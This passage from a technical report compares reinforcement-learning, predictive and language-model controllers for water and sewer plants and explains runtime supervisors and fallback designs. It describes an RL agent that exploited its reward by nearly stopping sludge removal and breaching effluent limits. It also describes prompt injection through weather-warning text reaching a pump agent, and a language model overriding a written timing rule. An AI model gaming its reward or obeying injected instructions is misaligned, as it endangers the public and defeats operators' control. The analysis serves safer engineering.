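The other characteristic failure happens in conditions well covered by the training data. RL finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, and if the reward leaves something out, that behaviour may be one that no operator would accept. Monsia's chlorine controller settled on injecting almost nothing because noise masked the useful signal in its reward. On BSM1, by contrast, researchers found an agent that had followed its reward correctly.

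### The agent that stopped removing sludge

Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, connected a simulation of BSM1 to standard RL software. (WRRF stands for water resource recovery facility, an American term for a wastewater plant.) They used BSM1's cost function, with variations, as the reward, so the agent received a higher reward for running the plant at lower cost. The function covers direct costs such as electricity and sludge disposal, plus a charge for pollution discharged in the treated water.

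The researchers first gave four RL algorithms a single control, the oxygen setpoint for the aerated chambers. Two of the four, including the method that Monsia used for chlorine, never produced an agent that met the effluent limits. Of the two that did, TD3 performed better. It adjusted the oxygen much as a conventional controller that follows the ammonium level would, and cut total cost by 1.8 per cent compared with the plant's baseline control.

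The researchers then let TD3 control more of the plant. With seven controls, it cut costs by 8.1 per cent and stayed within the limits. When they added control of sludge removal, the agent almost stopped removing sludge. The saving rose to 11.5 per cent, but the effluent exceeded the limits.

BSM1's standard cost index shows why sludge was such an attractive target. Alex and colleagues define it as

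$$OCI = AE + PE + ME + 5\,SP + 3\,EC$$

where $AE$, $PE$ and $ME$ are the daily electricity used for aeration, pumping and mixing in kWh, $SP$ is the sludge for disposal in kilograms a day, and $EC$ is any carbon that the plant adds to feed the bacteria. With the default controllers in dry weather, the terms come to:

| Cost term | Cost units per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sludge disposal | 12,203 | 74.5% |
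| Aeration | 3,698 | 22.6% |
| Pumping | 241 | 1.5% |
| Mixing | 240 | 1.5% |
| Added carbon | 0 | 0% |

Croll's team trained on variations of this function, so the table shows the relative size of the terms, not the exact reward. An agent that sets only the oxygen level can affect little beyond the cost of aeration, which is consistent with its small saving. Controlling sludge removal let the agent influence three-quarters of the operating cost.

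Against that stood the pollution charge. BSM1 converts each pollutant into "pollution units" with fixed weights: 30 per kilogram for organic nitrogen and ammonium, 10 for nitrate, 2 for suspended solids, and so on. Consider one kilogram of surplus sludge. Removing it costs 5 cost units. If it stays in the plant, it eventually adds to the solids in the settler, and some of that spills over the weir into the river. With the benchmark's weights and the usual make-up of its sludge, a kilogram that escapes this way adds about 6.6 pollution units. Let $p$ be the price of one pollution unit. Letting the kilogram escape is then cheaper than removing it whenever

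$$6.6\,p < 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.76$$

*Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* weights operating cost at 0.3, which gives a much higher $p$ of about 3.3. The escaped kilogram then counts for 22 units, more than four times as much as disposal. Which way of handling sludge earns the most reward therefore depends on a single weight chosen by whoever wrote the reward. Croll and colleagues suggest that BSM1's cost function may undervalue pollution.

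Timing probably helped as well. BSM1 normally removes about a tenth of its solids each day, so when removal stops, the disposal cost falls to zero immediately, but the solids take days to build up. The standard index partly guards against this because $SP$ counts solids that accumulate in the tanks as well as those sent for disposal. A reward that penalised only sludge sent for disposal would lack this protection. Alex and colleagues also advise against changing the removal rate in the benchmark's short tests, which score only one week of operation, although sludge stays in the plant for about nine days.

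The agent gained little from breaking the limits. Sludge control added only 3.4 percentage points to the saving, presumably because pollution charges consumed most of what it saved on disposal. The seven-control agent, trained with the same algorithm on the same kind of cost function, had behaved acceptably, so the reward was probably already flawed but did no harm until the agent could control sludge. Giving an agent control of another pump or valve is therefore a reason to retest the reward. *Unified control of diverse actions in a wastewater treatment activated sludge system* (2024), a journal paper using BSM1, reports that seven controls brought a benefit of 8.3 per cent, or $40,200 a year after paying for extra sensors, and says that controlling waste sludge "remains a challenge".

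### Learning by trial on a live plant

An agent that learns from rewards has to try some bad actions. In a simulator, these do no harm. On a real network, an agent that sets a chlorine dose every five minutes and picks a random dose 1 per cent of the time, which is a common way to explore, will send out about three random doses a day. An agent that learns from reward alone has to empty a tank, probably more than once, to learn that an empty tank is bad.

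Learning also takes far more trials than a plant could supply. Monsia's RL controller trained for 2.71 million steps, which would take nearly 26 years on a real network at one step every five minutes. Designers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience changes the policy, and comparing settings takes further training runs. Coblin and colleagues say that tuning settings on the real system is often infeasible where it is costly, risky or slow.

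The alternative is to learn from records or a simulator. Liu (*Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) had no simulator and used a plant's logs in a case study on chemical dosing. Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (*Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, 2026) calibrated a model of a real digester (a tank in which bacteria turn sludge into biogas) and trained a policy on 2.7 years of simulated operation. Their algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps the policy close to actions that appear in its data.

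Training a policy on plant logs avoids random trials on the plant, but it brings back the problem of extrapolation. Operators avoid dangerous settings, so the logs contain little data on what those settings do, and the policy may greatly overestimate how well an untried action would work. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduces that risk but also limits how much it can improve on the operators.

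### Delay and unmeasured states

An RL agent usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones. It maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With a decision every five minutes, water that takes two days to reach a tap arrives 576 steps after the dose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a common choice, a penalty for low chlorine at that tap counts for $0.99^{576}$ of its face value, or 0.3 per cent. Damage to sludge that appears after two weeks, with a decision every 15 minutes, counts for about one part in a million. The agent would in effect ignore both.

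A designer can raise the discount factor $\gamma$ so that distant harm counts. The agent must then learn which of several hundred earlier doses caused a low reading, while demand and temperature were also changing. Liu lists simultaneous control on several time scales as one difficulty of industrial plants. Yunus and colleagues report that human operators run full-scale digesters conservatively partly because feedback is delayed and observability is limited.

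A controller that cannot observe the full state of a plant must respond identically to any two states that produce the same readings. For example, on a night with little load, a wastewater plant that has lost a third of its bacteria may show the same ammonium level as a healthy one. Reducing aeration is reasonable in the healthy plant but harmful in the other.

Sometimes a controller cannot distinguish two situations because of the inputs its designers chose. *A review of pollution-based real-time modelling and control for sewage systems* describes RL agents that operate valves in a system with two ponds. Their inputs include the total rainfall forecast for the next 24 hours. A total of 20 mm could be a day of drizzle or a cloudburst at five o'clock, so the agent receives the same input for both, although only the cloudburst calls for emptying the ponds quickly.

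### Drift, and whether to keep learning

A control policy that worked when the utility installed it can become wrong as filters clog, pipes roughen, sensors lose accuracy and new housing adds demand. Engineers call this drift, and it affects every kind of controller. For example, a tank-level threshold that left six hours of supply ten years ago may leave four today.

Coblin and colleagues measured the effect at Drayton Valley. They trained an agent on six months of sensor data, then let it continue learning, at various learning rates, on data from April, May and July 2023. In April the lowest rates worked well, so the agent needed to change very little. As the test period moved further from the training data, agents with the lowest rates got worse. The agent only predicted sensor readings, so the result does not directly show how fast a control policy would deteriorate, but a controller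 that relied on those predictions would have inherited their errors.

*Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) proposes an agent that keeps learning after it is installed. Its reward reflects the electricity the station's pumps use. The agent first trains on an emulated station built from SCADA records, then moves to the real one and keeps adjusting to correct for differences between the two.

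A frozen policy doesn't change after training, so it gives the same output for the same input until somebody replaces it. It can become outdated, but the policy running the pumps is the one engineers tested. With continual learning, the first update replaces the tested policy. An agent that learns through a long dry summer may overwrite what it had learned about storms. If a chlorine sensor reads too high for a month, the agent can learn to dose too little, and it may keep doing so after a technician repairs the sensor. Continual learning also requires some exploration, which creates further hazards.

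For equipment that can hurt people, a frozen policy seems the better choice. Engineers retrain it away from the plant, test it again and install it as a new version. The utility then has to monitor for drift between versions and accept that the policy will be slightly out of date with the plant.

### Controllers that work against each other

Two controllers can each be correct and still fail together. Suppose the pressure in a district is off by an amount $e$, and two pump controllers each correct a share of the error at every step, $k_1$ and $k_2$. Then

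$$e_{t+1} = (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, e_t$$

With $k = 1$, either controller alone would remove the error in a single step. Together they overcorrect, and the error flips from $e$ to $-e$ and back indefinitely. If each has $k = 1.1$, the swings grow by 20 per cent a step until a pump reaches its limit. Testing either controller alone would not reveal the problem.

In a wastewater plant, controllers can affect one another through the water. BSM1's recirculation pump carries water, and any oxygen in it, from the last aerated chamber back to the unaerated first one. A controller that raises the oxygen at one end therefore disturbs another controller's regulation of nitrate at the other. *A multi-agent AI reinforcement-based digital multi-solution for optimal operation* lists such interactions among the reasons earlier attempts to optimise whole plants performed poorly. A single agent controlling the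 whole plant avoids this conflict, but its mistakes then affect all the equipment at once.

Rapid switching is a less obvious failure. A2C, one of the two successful algorithms in the first BSM1 experiment, met the effluent limits by alternating between very low and very high oxygen setpoints. Croll and colleagues judged this impractical on a real plant because of the wear on equipment. A large tank averages out the swings, so the treated water may look fine while the blowers wear out. BSM1 requires users to report how much a controller moves its equipment, as an indication of wear, but the cost index has no term for it, so an agent rewarded on that index gains nothing by changing the blowers' output gradually.

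A controller can easily run down storage reserve for the same reason. Keeping a tank low can save energy every day, because the pumps lift water to a lower level, but the benefit of a full tank appears only when something breaks. The treated-water reservoir at Lowermoor held about nine hours of supply when full, and an agent that kept it at 30 per cent would have left operators less than three hours to deal with a failed pump. If the training data contained no pump failures, it would have shown the energy saved by a low tank without the risk. An MPC can make a similar error when its plan stops at a fixed horizon, because its objective gives no value to water left in the tank after the last step unless the designer adds one.

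*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which sets out a pump-control task for RL, uses a reward that penalises the agent for switching pumps and for letting the tank level fall below 50. As the formula is written, the electricity penalty is at most 1 point per step, whereas the penalty for a level of 49.5 is 5 points. With those weights, an agent that runs the tank down to save a little power loses more reward than it gains.

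### Whether a better reward is enough

Many of these failures look like calculation errors, and correcting the calculation fixes some of them. With a higher pollution price, the BSM1 agent would probably have continued removing sludge. Croll and colleagues rightly conclude that reward functions must accurately reflect operational goals and regulatory limits.

An agent that maximises reward will violate a safety limit whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty, so a penalty does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. Suppose that running with a thinner safety margin earns 2 extra points of reward a day and causes a violation on one day in 1,000. With a penalty of 1,000 points, violations lose the agent an average of 1 point a day, so the thinner margin still earns more reward. The penalty has to exceed 2,000 points before the safer margin earns more. For an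 accident that happens on one day in 100,000, the penalty has to exceed 200,000 points, and the agent would on average need centuries of simulated operation to encounter the accident once.

Very large penalties for rare events make the reward noisy, which slows or stops learning. The agent may also learn to do as little as possible, which is often dangerous in water systems. Constrained RL instead adjusts the penalty automatically during training until violations fall within a set limit. That limit normally applies to the average, so an agent can meet it and still have a short period of severe violations.

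The argument for penalties is strongest in model predictive control. With an accurate model and a feasible plan, a sufficiently steep penalty provably gives the same plan as a hard limit under fairly mild conditions, although the plant may still depart from that plan if the model is wrong. A trained neural network has no such guarantee, because it doesn't recompute the penalty when it acts. The penalty only shaped its weights during training, in the situations that training included. Enforcing a limit in other situations requires a safeguard that acts when each command is issued, such as a separate program that checks the setpoint before it reaches the pump.

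## Why the requirements do not depend on whether the agent is generative

The argument for holding rules, optimisers, trained neural networks and language models to the same requirements is that a given command has the same effect on a pump whichever of them sends it. A program can therefore check a setpoint before it reaches the pump without identifying its source.

### The argument in steps

A controller does physical harm only when one of its commands reaches equipment. An agent that computes a disastrous valve closure does no physical harm if it is not connected to the valve.

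The equipment then responds to the command in the same way, whatever produced it. A valve that shuts too fast causes the same pressure surge whether a timer or a chatbot closed it. In the plant equation introduced earlier, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, d_t)$, the policy $\pi$ affects the next state only through the action $a_t$ it chooses.

The dangerous commands are therefore a property of the plant. If $H$ is the set of harmful states, such as a burst main or an overflowing tank, the dangerous combinations of state and command are

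$$D = \{(x, a) : f(x, a, d) \in H \text{ for some plausible disturbance } d\}.$$

For slow harms, such as the loss of treatment bacteria, the same definition applies to a sequence of commands. An engineer can work out much of $D$ before anyone chooses a controller. The limits on commands, the independent protection behind those limits, and the fallback for when the agent stops must therefore work for any source of commands.

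Few critics would dispute the physics. The first step does have exceptions, because a generative agent can cause harm without commanding anything, for instance by telling an operator that a contaminated well is clean. Those exceptions add requirements for generative agents and remove none from the others. The weak point is the move from "the same command does the same harm" to "every controller needs the same protection", because some controllers issue dangerous commands far more often than others. If a controller issues $\lambda$ dangerous commands a year and the protection misses a fraction $p$ of them, harm occurs at a rate of

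$$\lambda p \text{ times a year.}$$

Suppose an interlock fails to block one dangerous command in 100. Harm then occurs about once in 1,000 years if the controller issues a dangerous command every ten years, but about once in eight years if it issues one every month. A critic can therefore accept that both controllers need an interlock and still argue that the second needs a more reliable one.

### Three controllers on the same seven pumps

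The sewer study by Tian and colleagues allows a fairly direct comparison because level-triggered rules, an MPC and a language-model agent all run the same seven pumps through the same ten storms in simulation. One pumping station has a 6,410 m³ storage tank, and the other's holds only 291 m³.

The agent has two parts, both built on language models. One collects official rainstorm warnings from weather-service websites and turns them into a structured forecast. The other combines that forecast with readings from 13 places in the sewers and written operating advice, then recommends which pumps to start before the rain arrives. It begins from the commands the existing controller would have sent, and its instructions allow it to switch pumps on but never off.

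The table gives the flooding and overflow in four of the storms, in thousands of cubic metres, with the reduction compared with the rules.

| Storm | Level rules | MPC | Language-model agent | Reduction by MPC | Reduction by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.6 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 113.4 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| 7 | 146.9 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| 9 | 207.7 | 34.2 | 64.2 | 83.5% | 69.1% |

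Across all ten storms, the agent cut the volume by 69.1 to 90.6 per cent, compared with 78.9 to 95.3 per cent for the MPC. The MPC did better in every storm, but it had an idealised forecast, data and computing time, so its results are closer to an upper limit than to those of a system a utility could install. Some large differences are also hard to see in the percentages. In storm 9, the agent released nearly twice as much water as the MPC.

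These results are weaker evidence about language models than they seem. The ten storms come from only four wet spells, and some of their dates overlap, so they provide fewer than ten independent tests. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to the weather warnings and the operating advice. A short rule that started the same pumps whenever a warning was in force might have produced much of the same improvement, but the study did not test one.

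The researchers also tested how much the wording of the prompts mattered by swapping in synonyms, such as "alert" for "early warning", and rerunning the simulations. For the steadiest of the four language models, the standard deviation of performance was 4.8 per cent of the mean, and the other three varied more. One swap replaced the Chinese term for a severe rainstorm with the name of a higher official grade, so some of the variation may be a reasonable response to a different message. Still, the rules and the MPC have no equivalent weakness, because their inputs are numbers.

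If the agent's recommendation fails a timing check, the existing rules keep controlling the pumps. Engineers have reached much the same design for non-generative agents. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a supervisory layer that accepts an RL action only if it meets set stability and safety conditions, and otherwise hands over to a fallback controller.

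The sewer agent's version is weaker because the timing check is itself a prompt to a language model. The prompt's rule is that a pump should not start early if the rain is more than an hour away and none is falling, which ordinary code could test in one line. A sample log for the first storm marks all 1,069 checks as too early, yet the paper attributes a 74.6 per cent reduction in that storm to the agent and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

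The sample outputs show why a written instruction is not a hard limit. In one, for 6 am on 19 August 2015, the model MiniMax-M3 estimated that rain would start in about 11 hours and cited the one-hour rule. It still recommended starting a pump, based on another instruction that allowed moderate pumping in normal conditions.

Letting the agent switch pumps on creates a separate hazard. The level rules stop the first station's pumps when the tank falls to 0.5 m, but the agent may override an "off" command, so in principle it could restart a pump below that level and run it dry. This can overheat a real pump, though not a simulated one. A low-level cut-out wired to the pump would prevent the damage. The station also needs one with the rule-based controller, because a technician can mistype a stop level. The published prompts are inconsistent about whether the agent modifies commands from the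 level rules or from an RL controller, but the cut-out is necessary in either case.

### Faults that differ

Language models have several faults that other controllers lack. Latifi and colleagues list fabricated results among them. In a control room, this might be a tank level that no sensor measured. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which uses language-model agents to help plants recover from faults, argues that such agents need plant-specific knowledge, which is usually scattered across engineering documents. The knowledge supplied can also be wrong. The sewer agent's prompt gives starting levels of 3.0 and 4.0 m for the pumps at the first station, but the rules in the simulation start those pumps between 0.8 and 1.4 m.

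Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. According to the security company Trend Micro, any agent whose reasoning depends on a language model is vulnerable, for example through a web page or a document. Tian's design puts the text of the weather warnings into the same prompt that produces the pump commands, so anyone who could alter the warning page could try to influence the pumps. False data can also mislead an MPC, but a falsified rainfall figure can only misstate the rain, not give the controller new instructions.

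A generative agent may also have an open-ended set of actions. A neural network with seven outputs can only set seven pumps. Latifi and colleagues describe generative agents that write and refine their own code to optimise pumping, and nobody can list in advance everything such code might do on a control network. Designers can remove most of this difference by restricting the agent's output. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) lets a language model in a water-treatment setting choose only how much to drain from a tank and for how long, in a fixed format, and evaluates each proposal against alternatives. An engineer can then limit those two numbers, as with any other controller.

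Evidence on how well language models handle direct control is mixed. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* reports that a language model failed to regulate a process directly. The model did better when it only adjusted the settings of a conventional feedback controller, although its adjustments became irregular when a measurement kept drifting. *WaterAdmin* (2026), which presents a system for community water networks, describes language models as potentially too slow for real-time control. Tian's team reports response times below 50 milliseconds, a surprisingly fast result for a language model that is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

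Non-generative agents can fail in ways that do not involve language. An RL agent can exploit its reward, as the simulated wastewater agent did when it almost stopped removing sludge. An MPC can plan with a model that no longer matches the pipes. During a storm unlike anything in its training, a trained network can output an oxygen setpoint without any sign that it is extrapolating. These faults are in one respect harder to catch than those of a generative agent, because a policy network outputs a number with no explanation. MiniMax-M3's stated reasoning revealed that it had set aside the one-hour rule, though such explanations do not always reflect what determined the output.

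The two lists overlap, since a language model is also a neural network and can also extrapolate badly. Some systems also combine both kinds of agent. In *WaterAdmin*, language-model agents set targets for pressure and tank levels, and an optimiser trained by machine learning controls the pumps and valves to meet them. A regulation that covered only generative agents would exclude the optimiser, even though it operates the equipment.

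Some industry guidance encourages this kind of gap. Chandrasekeran (2025), in *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities*, a white paper for the International Water Association, rates the autonomy of traditional AI as low, generative AI as medium and agentic AI as high. The paper's example of agentic AI is adjusting pump schedules according to energy and demand. An MPC can do the same, and a timer can do it more crudely. A controller's autonomy depends on what the utility connects it to, so a utility that followed this ranking could give an older kind of controller full command of its pumps with too little protection.

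### Repeatable output and safe output

One apparent advantage of non-generative agents is that a rule, or a frozen neural network without a random element, always returns the same command for the same readings. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input because developers usually build randomness into it, as CISA and eight other agencies note in their joint guidance.

Repeatability helps investigators, who can replay the readings from an accident and reproduce the controller's command. It also means that a test result holds for the exact input tested. However, a repeatable controller that responds dangerously to some input will do so whenever that input occurs. For example, it will underdose chlorine every time the sensor reads higher than the true level. If a utility installs identical copies at 20 pumping stations, one storm can trigger the same mistake at all of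 them.

Exact inputs also rarely recur. A trained network that passes a test with a tank at 2.31 m and a flow of 140 litres a second could still fail at 2.32 m and 141 litres a second, because the output of a repeatable function can jump between neighbouring inputs. The jumps in the sewer rules are at the published levels, whereas the locations of those in a trained network may be unknown.

Conversely, an unrepeatable controller can be harmless. A program that picks an oxygen setpoint at random between 1.9 and 2.1 mg/L does no damage if the plant runs well anywhere in that range. Non-generative agents can also use randomness. Tian's MPC searches for pump schedules with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a set of candidate solutions around partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point may return different schedules. Safety depends on whether every command the controller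 could plausibly send stays out of $D$.

### What the nine agencies' guidance covers

The most prominent official document on AI in operational technology is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, a group of nine agencies from seven countries. The agencies defined its scope by technique, so it concentrates on machine learning and language models and is optional for logic-based automation.

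The agencies' definition of an AI agent includes systems that combine several machine-learning methods and act autonomously, with or without a language model. A reinforcement-learning pump controller is therefore within the main scope. Level rules fall within the optional part of the scope, and model predictive control with a hand-written hydraulic model presumably does too. All of the guidance is voluntary, including its advice on testing, monitoring and failsafe design.

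The agencies do single out language models in one respect. They say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and give fabrication as the reason. In the same passage, they warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. They also say that language models typically work in a company's business layers, on data exported from the plant, while machine learning is typically used nearer the equipment. Tian's agent, which selects pump commands, is well outside that typical use of language models.

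This warning applies to one technology by name, but it can be reconciled with the argument from authority over equipment. The same guidance counts some safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that shut a process down at a hard limit, as AI without machine learning. The agencies can accept those systems for safety decisions and reject language models because engineers can verify a fixed shutdown function and can't yet verify a language model to anything like that standard. On this reading, Tian's timing check is the part of the design that most clearly conflicts with the guidance, because a language model decides whether the fallback stays in control.

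### The case for treating simple controllers more lightly

The best objection to uniform requirements is that some agents are much easier to verify than others. The rule-based controller in Tian's study fits in a table of 14 numbers, a start level and a stop level for each of the seven pumps. A pump runs above its start level, stays off below its stop level, and stays in its current state in between. An engineer could check all 21 cases in a morning. No one can check every case for a language model that reads free text, or for most trained networks. Putting the rule-based controller through months of trials designed for a neural network would waste money that a small utility could spend on a spare level sensor.

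The objection is right about the trials, but the rule-based station still needs protection because those 21 cases test only the controller, not anything connected to it. Suppose the level sensor at the smaller station sticks at 0.9 m, just below the lowest stop level. The rules, working correctly, keep all three pumps off. With an inflow of 100 litres a second, an empty 291 m³ tank fills in about 49 minutes. The station needs a separate high-level switch, as it would if a language model ran the pumps. At Sandy City, a dosing pump in manual mode caused the overdose with no AI involved.

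The way out is to separate the requirement from the evidence. The requirement is a limit on risk, such as "this pump must not run with the tank below 0.5 m, except at a rate lower than some agreed figure". That figure depends on the harm, so it stays the same when the controller changes. The evidence that a particular controller meets it can be brief or very long:

| Controller | Evidence that it respects the low-level limit |
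|---|---|
| Level rules | Read the stop levels; feed in a falling level signal and see the pumps stop |
| MPC | Check that the limit is a hard constraint; test what happens when the solver finds no plan or runs late |
| RL policy | Simulate many storms and near-empty tanks; repeat after every retraining |
| Language-model agent | Run the same simulations several times over, with reworded inputs and planted instructions; repeat whenever the model changes |

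A technician tests the cut-out on the pump itself the same way in all four cases.

Controllers do differ in $\lambda$, the yearly number of dangerous commands, as the critic pointed out, but a utility can claim a low $\lambda$ only if it has evidence for it. For the level rules, most of that evidence comes from reading the settings. For a controller that nobody can analyse, it has to come from running the controller. By a standard statistical rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that $\lambda$ is below 0.1 takes about 30 years of operation without a dangerous command. Simulation can supply those years, but only for the conditions that the simulator includes. A utility without such evidence should assume that dangerous commands will be frequent, and either install protection that can handle them or keep the agent from commanding the equipment.

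## Checking every command before it reaches a pump or valve

A runtime supervisor is a separate program that checks each of the agent's commands before passing it on to the equipment. Control engineers also call it a safety filter, a policy supervisor or run-time assurance.

The supervisor first rejects any command that arrives late, isn't a number or lies outside the machine's range. For each remaining command, it predicts the effect on the plant and checks whether the result lies within the operating envelope, the range of states and commands within which the agent may act. If it does, the supervisor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it trims the command to a safe value or replaces it with one from a simpler controller.

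### A limit that moves with the tank level

Take a tank with a floor area of 400 m² whose level must stay between 1.5 and 4.5 m. A pump fills it at 0 to 300 m³/h, customers draw 120 to 240 m³/h, and the agent sets the pump once an hour. With level $h$, pumping rate $u$ and demand $d$, the level an hour later is

$$h' = h + \frac{u - d}{400}.$$

A fixed limit, such as "never more than 300 m³/h", is the easiest check to build, and a PLC can enforce it. It doesn't protect this tank, because 300 m³/h is harmless at 2.5 m and may overfill the tank at 4.35 m. The limit has to depend on the level. The supervisor can't know the next hour's demand, so it assumes the lowest demand when checking for overflow and the highest when checking for emptying:

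$$240 - 400(h - 1.5) \;\le\; u \;\le\; 120 + 400(4.5 - h).$$

At 4.35 m, the largest safe command is 120 + 400 × 0.15 = 180 m³/h. If the agent requests 300 m³/h, the supervisor sends 180. Sending 300 would raise the level to 4.80 m after an hour in which customers drew only 120 m³.

| Level | Lowest safe command (m³/h) | Highest safe command (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 240 | 300 |
| 1.8 m | 120 | 300 |
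| 2.1 to 4.05 m | 0 | 300 |
| 4.35 m | 0 | 180 |
| 4.5 m | 0 | 120 |

When the level is between 2.1 and 4.05 m, the agent can issue any command. At every level within the limits, the supervisor has at least one safe command to send, as long as demand stays in its normal range.

The level can rise higher during the hour than the hourly sum shows. A fixed-speed pump can't deliver 180 m³/h, but it can run at 300 m³/h for 36 minutes, which moves the same volume. If it runs at the start of a low-demand hour, the level climbs to 4.62 m before falling back to 4.50 m. Running it in the last 36 minutes keeps the level at or below 4.50 m throughout. The supervisor therefore has to check the highest level during the hour as well as the level at the end.

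### Looking further than one step

Suppose a fire raises demand to 360 m³/h for three hours. Even at full pumping, the tank loses 60 m³ an hour, which lowers its level by 0.15 m an hour and 0.45 m in total. If the level is 1.6 m when the fire starts, it will fall below the tank's lower limit of 1.5 m whatever the agent commands. The agent's lower limit must therefore be 1.95 m.

That figure assumes that the pump goes to full speed the moment the fire starts. A supervisor that acts only on the hour may respond up to an hour late. During that hour, customers and firefighters together draw 120 m³ more than the highest demand the supervisor allowed for, which leaves the tank up to 0.30 m below the planned level. The level then falls another 0.30 m during two more hours at full pumping. An hourly supervisor therefore needs a floor of 2.10 m, or a fire signal that lets it act at once.

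*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines its supervisor using what control theory calls the "maximal controlled-invariant safe set", the largest set of states from which some series of commands can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. A good envelope lies inside that set, which can be much smaller than the range between the alarm levels.

Rate limits make the set smaller. They cap how much a command may change from one step to the next, usually to protect equipment. Suppose the treatment works that feeds the pump can change its output by only 60 m³/h each hour. The pump is running at 300 m³/h, demand is 120 m³/h and the tank level is 4.05 m. A check that looks only one hour ahead would allow another hour at 300, because the level would reach exactly 4.50 m. But the works can't go below 240 in the following hour, so the tank would rise to 4.80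 m. Starting the slowdown at 4.05 m, with hourly rates of 240, 180 and then 120, would have brought the level to 4.50 m and held it there.

The prediction must cover the time the slowest equipment needs to respond. The valve speed limits that guard against pressure surge belong in the PLC because it acts far more often than a supervisory controller that runs hourly.

### The nearest safe command

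When a supervisor trims a command, it usually changes it as little as possible. Engineers call this projection:

$$u_{safe} = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, U(h)} \lVert u - u_{agent} \rVert$$

Here $U(h)$ is the set of safe commands at the current level. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) uses this kind of filter, which makes the smallest change to the agent's command that satisfies the constraints. For a single pump, projection just reduces the command from 300 to 180.

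With several machines, the nearest command depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose two pumps feed the tank, the agent requests 200 and 100 m³/h, and the tank can take 180 in total. By ordinary distance, the nearest command cuts each pump by 60, to 140 and 40. If the smaller pump can't run below 50 m³/h, the nearest workable pair is 130 and 50. If one command is a flow and the other a chlorine dose, the designer also has to decide how large a change in flow counts as much as a change of 1 mg/L in the dose.

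Some supervisors start trimming commands earlier, using a control barrier function to restrict how quickly the plant may approach a limit. In this tank, the function might let the level rise by only half of the remaining headroom each hour, which would cut the largest allowed command at 4.35 m from 180 to 150 m³/h. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that such filters can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth, and that they have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The computing load hardly matters when a pump gets one command an hour, but it could matter on a small PLC that acts every second.

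### Switching to a fallback controller

Another option is to replace the agent's command. In the Simplex design, a monitor chooses between a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified and a simple one that engineers trust. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally designed to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. The idea is much older than today's learned controllers, since the reference list of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) includes a 1998 conference paper on such upgrades.

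*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a simple form of this check. A monitor predicts the state one step ahead under the agent's command. If that state is safe, the command goes to the plant unaltered. Otherwise, the plant receives the backup controller's command.

A monitor that returns control to the agent as soon as the agent's request is safe may wear out the pump through frequent starts. Suppose the fallback is to stop the pump, the agent requests 300 m³/h every hour, and demand stays at 120 m³/h. Starting at 4.35 m, the fallback stops the pump and the level drops to 4.05 m. The agent's next request is now safe, so the pump starts and fills the tank to 4.50 m. The fallback then stops the pump for two hours, and the agent starts it again. The pump starts twice in every five hours. If the agent gets control back only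 once the level is below 3.5 m, the pump starts once in five hours, and the tank receives the same amount of water.

The return rule needs its own threshold, well inside the limit that triggered the switch. It is also sensible to require that the agent's commands would have passed the check for several steps in a row. If the switch followed a crash or a missing sensor reading, a person should decide whether to return control to the agent, because the fault may still be there even when the tank is half full.

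The fallback controller also has to be safe from the state in which it takes over, and an old, trusted controller may not be. Suppose the fallback starts the pump when the tank level drops to 1.7 m. The agent has kept the level at or above its floor of 1.95 m, and a fire begins with the level at that floor and the pump off. The level falls at 0.9 m an hour and reaches 1.7 m after 17 minutes. The pump then runs at full capacity for the rest of the fire, but the level still ends at about 1.29 m.

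Engineers can prove in advance from which states a simple fallback works, but this may not be feasible for a more complicated one, such as an MPC. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof. For the tank, the system would simulate the fallback, with a fire included, from the level the agent's command leads to before letting the command through. The paper's case studies are groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. The aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

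Blending passes control gradually from one controller to the other, which avoids the sudden jump. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* considers blending hard to verify because the plant spends time under a mixture of the two controllers rather than either one alone. The paper favours Simplex where computing power and time are limited.

### The policy supervisor at Aalborg

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (2021), Jorge Val Ledesma, Rafał Wisniewski and Carsten Kallesøe of Aalborg University put a supervisor in front of a pump controller that learns while it runs. Ledesma extended the work in a 2022 doctoral thesis with the same title. The three researchers tested the system on real pumps and pipes at laboratory scale.

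The learner starts with an arbitrary policy and must learn to keep the water in a tank near a target level with gentle pumping. In one of the thesis's simulations without a supervisor, the water fell to the tank's minimum level over the first 15 days before the learner found a better policy.

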